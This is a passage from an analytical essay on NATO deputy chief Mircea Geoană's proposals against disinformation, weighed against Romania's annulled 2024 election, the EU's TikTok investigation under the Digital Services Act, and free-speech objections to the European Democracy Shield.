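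The experiments also measured attitudes rather than votes, and an average shift of five points on a scale of agreement doesn't mean that 5% of people would vote differently. Most of the experiments concerned policies, whereas Romanians were choosing among many candidates, all campaigning at once. It matters less here that the effects fade, because a campaign in the last weeks before a vote only has to work until election day.

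Anyone claiming that the campaign decided the result would have to prove that Georgescu would have missed the run-off without it. About 9.4 million people voted, and he finished roughly four points ahead of Lasconi. If the voters he won through the campaign would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have had to bring him about 375,000 of them. The number is smaller if they would otherwise have voted for his rivals. A campaign with a very large audience could plausibly have won that many votes, but nobody has shown that this one did.

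Geoană's theory was mainly about trust, which these experiments did not set out to measure. More than half of Romanians doubted their elections months before Georgescu's rise. By April 2025, EDMO was tracking a coordinated spread of claims that the EU and other foreign actors had staged a coup against Romanian democracy. Those claims drew on the annulment of the election. Nobody has determined how much distrust the TikTok campaign caused and how much the annulment did.

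## Geoană's remedies and the dispute over platforms

Geoană wanted NATO to watch for disinformation, rebut it and help make societies harder to manipulate. He set out most of this in his 2021 speeches in Riga and Kuwait. Very little of it concerns how social media companies decide what people see, which became the main issue in Romania in 2024.

### Monitoring, communication and resilience

In Riga, Geoană said NATO had to get better at understanding the "information environment", roughly everything that people in a society read, watch and pass on. He thought this would take well-trained staff with the right technology. In Kuwait, he said the difficulty was detecting and analysing a false story in time to limit the harm. He promised that NATO would keep looking for hostile activity aimed at its members.

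He also called for NATO and national governments to spend more on strategic communications, an institution's planned use of its own messages and media. He wanted the alliance to use "fact based, credible communications" so that its publics, partners and adversaries "hear NATO's story first". He thought that actions, and sometimes silence, could communicate as well as words. NATO would debunk false stories that were already circulating, as it did in its July 2020 report and on Setting the Record Straight, a web page that rebuts Russian claims about the alliance. He did not say how NATO would find out whether people who had believed a false story saw the rebuttal.

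Geoană was more specific about resilience. Since 2016 the allies had measured themselves against baseline requirements, and before the June 2021 summit Stoltenberg proposed clearer and more measurable national targets. Geoană told the Riga audience that the targets would cover communications, undersea cables, energy and water supplies. Governments would also regularly check critical infrastructure for weaknesses, including foreign ownership. He added that resilience now needed the "whole of society", including the media, companies, universities and civil society.

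The targets he listed concern physical systems, while his account of disinformation was about trust. It is much harder to set a target for confidence in parliament than for spare cables, which engineers can check. His 2024 speech in The Hague had the same gap. Geoană described a questionnaire on which allies had reported their cyber defences line by line, giving NATO its first quantifiable measure of them, but he described nothing similar for disinformation.

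Someone in the Riga audience asked whether work on resilience against disinformation should count towards the 2% of GDP that allies had pledged to spend on defence. Geoană talked about indicators and budgets, then said "the answer is yes", but he agreed only that allies would have to reflect resilience in how they invest in security. A government could accept that and still leave media education out of its defence figures. The allies came closer to the questioner's idea in 2025, when they adopted a 5% target and let up to 1.5% of GDP go to items such as infrastructure protection and civil resilience.

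His fourth remedy was joint work with other democracies. He said NATO's public diplomacy staff were already fighting disinformation with EU colleagues and working with the G7's strategic communications group. In *Keynote speech by HRVP Kaja Kallas at the 2026 Conference*, delivered in March, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kallas (2026), said the US State Department had since stopped most of its work against foreign interference, and that the G7 and NATO had slowed theirs as a result.

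In his video message to the Chișinău conference, Geoană also proposed using AI for defence. He added that NATO was working on clear policies for using new technologies ethically and fairly, according to Mînzat's undated report, *The Republic of Moldova must use AI tools to counter propaganda*. He didn't name a tool or say what it should do. Software that finds networks of fake accounts is very different from software that writes replies to them, and the second would raise its own ethical questions.

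### What he asked of technology companies

In these three speeches, Geoană did not ask social media platforms to take any specific steps, such as removing fake accounts, labeling political advertising, opening their data to researchers or changing their algorithms. He may have done so elsewhere.

He talked about technology companies mainly as sources of innovation. In Riga he said the private sector now produced more than 80% of innovation with security implications, and that NATO was working with start-ups, accelerators and "some of the big tech giants". In The Hague he said the private sector was "in the driving seat" on cyber and asked how the military could benefit from what industry knows. He also said the industry had grown up with a "peacetime mindset" and now needed a new one. All this was about defending networks, and sharing knowledge about hackers does not by itself stop fake accounts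 from exploiting a company's feed.

It is partly a matter of his job, since NATO has no power to regulate a platform. The EU does.

### The case for binding law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. The European Commission enforces these obligations and can fine a company up to 6% of its global turnover. For TikTok, the maximum fine could approach two billion dollars, according to Lupu's *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* (2026).

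People who favour binding rules can point to the platforms' record on voluntary ones. Between 2022 and 2025 the major platforms cut their commitments under the EU's disinformation code by nearly a third, and their fact-checking commitments by more than 60%. These figures come from *The battle for the mind*, a 2026 commentary for the European Council on Foreign Relations by the head of the company Alto Intelligence. It adds that TikTok strengthened its measures against coordinated manipulation in Romania only after the court had annulled the election and the Commission had opened an investigation. The commentary still concludes that Europe needs better coordination and no new regulation. Its evidence suggests that platforms do more when a regulator is watching, though that could also be an argument for enforcing existing law.

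Kallas takes the second view. She said the best approach was to apply existing rules, and that governments needed the "political courage" to do so. But she also wondered whether it was a mistake to entrust democratic debate to networks that large American and Chinese companies control.

The TikTok case is the main test so far. The Commission asked the company for information five days after the first round of Romania's election, ordered it to preserve data on 5 December 2024, and opened formal proceedings on 17 December. It was the EU's third investigation of TikTok, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, it examines three things:

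- whether coordinated or automated accounts could exploit TikTok's recommendation system
- how TikTok handled political advertising, given evidence that paid influencers got around its ban
- whether its precautions suited the regional and linguistic features of national elections.

Almost two years later, the Commission has not reached a decision. In October 2026 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was still seeking a large amount of information and evidence from TikTok, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). In November Veridica's *Breaking Fake News*, a Romanian television programme, reported that the result was still pending. The Commission has acted against TikTok on other grounds, accusing it on 6 November of breaking EU rules through the "rabbit hole" effect, according to Sîrbu (2026), *UE acuză TikTok că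 încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*.

Nobody has settled how much a platform must do about election risks. Albert reports that TikTok's auditor, KPMG, declined to give an opinion on the company's risk management because it did not know the criteria behind the Commission's case. It is also hard to distinguish manipulation from ordinary users' enthusiasm. The campaign group Global Witness found in an experiment that TikTok's feed strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi, but either could have produced that result. Some of the organising took place on Telegram, which was too small to fall under the DSA's strictest duties. A channel there gave thousands of volunteers material to post and told them to personalise it, which helped them avoid spam filters.

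DailyBusiness.ro notes that TikTok reported removing six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. This shows that the company was looking for such networks, but not how many it missed.

### Romania's late request for help

Romania had a quicker option before the vote, since national authorities can bring the Commission and the platforms together at a round table ahead of an election. Lupu reports that Slovakia took part in one in February 2024, before its presidential election. Luxembourg, Slovenia, Austria and Ireland also asked for help before they voted, and Luxembourg asked twice. Romania held several elections that year but asked only after Georgescu had won the first round. Its first meeting with the Commission and the platforms took place on 29 November, five days after that round.

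ANCOM, which coordinates the DSA in Romania, replied that the law contains no specific procedure for requesting such a meeting and doesn't oblige any country to request one. Both points may be correct, but five other countries arranged meetings. A Commission spokesperson said national coordinators organise them at their own discretion, so ANCOM was free to call one. The danger was also publicly known, since Geoană had warned about the presidential election on television in April.

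Nobody can say that a meeting would have changed the result, but the episode casts some doubt on the view that Europe mainly lacks legal powers. It also shows a weakness in the "whole of society" approach, because sharing responsibility so widely may leave no one in particular responsible for making the phone call.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of the EU's approach fear that defending against foreign manipulation will turn into supervising domestic debate. In 2026 they have mainly criticised the European Democracy Shield, a programme the Commission presented in November 2025. Its main component is a centre that pools information from member states, develops early-warning systems and coordinates responses. Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026) reported that the European Parliament adopted recommendations for strengthening the Shield in September 2026, by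 420 votes to 220 with 26 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026), the committee that proposed them had called for binding tools, stronger sanctions and a legal mandate for the centre.

Petra Steger of Austria's far-right Freedom Party called the programme a "censorship shield" in the FPÖ's *Democracy Shield wird zum Zensurschild* (2026), and said its name was itself disinformation. Alexandersson (2026) makes a more careful criticism in *EU:s demokratisköld*, written for a Swedish internet-freedom site. Alexandersson accepts the aim of stopping covert foreign operations, but objects that the Parliament also wants to use the DSA against domestic disinformation, give "verified sources" more visibility and cut off advertising money from content classed as disinformation. If officials fund or recognise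 the fact-checkers, and platforms then use their verdicts to rank posts, the state gains influence over what citizens see without banning anything.

As Alexandersson acknowledges, the Parliament's report is only a statement of opinion. The TikTok case is also narrower than critics fear. Investigators can establish whether fake accounts manipulated a feed, or whether influencers hid payments, without deciding whether any video was true. Regnier said the purpose was to ensure that results reflect voters' choices, not to decide who should win.

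That is a good defence of rules on fake accounts and hidden money, but not of a rule that promotes "verified sources", because someone has to choose them. Alexandersson is right to worry about this, especially in a country where a court has already cancelled an election on incomplete evidence. Albert describes an open letter from November 2024 in which twenty-one Romanian civil society groups criticised the Commission and ANCOM for doing too little with the platforms. They also criticised national authorities for haphazard attempts to restrict online speech.

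Publishing the evidence would help, because a large fine based on secret documents would persuade few people who already distrust the annulment. Romania's first submissions to the Commission were classified. Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the Parliament's committee on the Shield, said the Commission must publish the results of its investigations into platforms, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026).

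This objection mostly does not apply to Geoană's proposals, since he wanted NATO to add its own messages and did not ask anyone to remove posts. Monitoring is the exception, because hostile campaigns exploit real grievances, and an analyst searching for their themes will also find citizens who sincerely hold the same views. He limited monitoring to hostile activity by foreign actors but did not explain how analysts should distinguish it from those citizens' posts.

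### NATO as a judge of truth

NATO also has a stake in the disputes it proposes to settle. In a speech in Riga, Geoană spoke of both fact-based communication and strengthening "NATO's narrative", as if the two could never conflict. People who already distrust the alliance have little reason to accept its judgment of claims about itself.

The objection is weakest where NATO has direct knowledge, as it did of whether Stoltenberg had written the letter about withdrawing troops from Lithuania. The objection is much stronger on political questions, such as whether NATO's expansion made Europe safer. Officials are entitled to argue their side of that question, but they would be wrong to treat disagreement as a myth to debunk.

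Officials also damage their credibility when they claim more than they can show. Geoană's talk of Russian and Chinese attacks in Kuwait conflicts with the later evidence pointing to Belarus. Kallas said that "thousands of AI-powered bot accounts" had flooded platforms with deepfakes during Romania's campaign. She gave no source, and AI's known role in that campaign is small.

NATO could get around the problem by leaving more of the communication to others. *The NATO Washington Summit and Disinformation*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, argued in 2024 that countering Russian manipulation was not enough. It proposed a NATO centre that would work with civil society groups and give citizens data, analysis and educational tools. Readers may find independent groups more believable than a military alliance, though less so if they learn that NATO pays them.

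### Whether rebuttal and education work

Geoană offered no evidence in Riga or Kuwait that debunking changes minds. The quick exposure of the Lithuanian letter is encouraging but proves little, because such a clumsy forgery might have failed without any rebuttal.

Debunkers have serious trouble responding fast enough. The ECFR commentary found that after drone sightings and airspace closures in Poland, Denmark and Germany in autumn 2025, coordinated pro-Russian versions of events were circulating within 15 to 45 minutes, well before officials issued verified statements. The commentary recommends that governments respond before they have formally identified the culprit. This need not risk repeating the mistake over Belarus, because officials can deny a false story without naming its author, as the Lithuanian ministry could with the letter. The timings show when the stories appeared, but not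 how many people believed them or whether a faster denial would have helped.

Blocking the source also has limits. GMF found that accounts on YouTube and Reddit still spread material from Russia's RT after both platforms had banned the outlet. Some linked to copies on other sites, and some used software to turn RT's articles into audio.

Media education could in principle help with stories that nobody has yet rebutted. But participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell when a persuader was inventing facts, which suggests that a general warning about falsehoods won't achieve much. Teaching people to check who runs an account, or where a quotation first appeared, may be more useful. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who had taken such a course with similar people who had not, preferably some months after the course.

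Kallas's best example of success is Moldova's 2025 election. By her account, Russia spent an estimated €200–300 million supporting pro-Russian voices there, but the pro-Russian side lost. The authorities warned voters early, exposed interference and introduced prison sentences for vote-buying. Television stars, musicians, charities and the Church joined a campaign about the benefits of EU membership, and most villages had a tangible benefit, such as a playground or running water.

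This is the nearest thing to Geoană's "whole of society" in practice, though Kallas was praising work in which her own staff took part. So many measures ran at once that nobody can tell which ones mattered, or whether the pro-European side would have won anyway. The playgrounds and water pipes, the part of the response that NATO cannot supply, fit his theory particularly well because he thought disinformation exploits real grievances.
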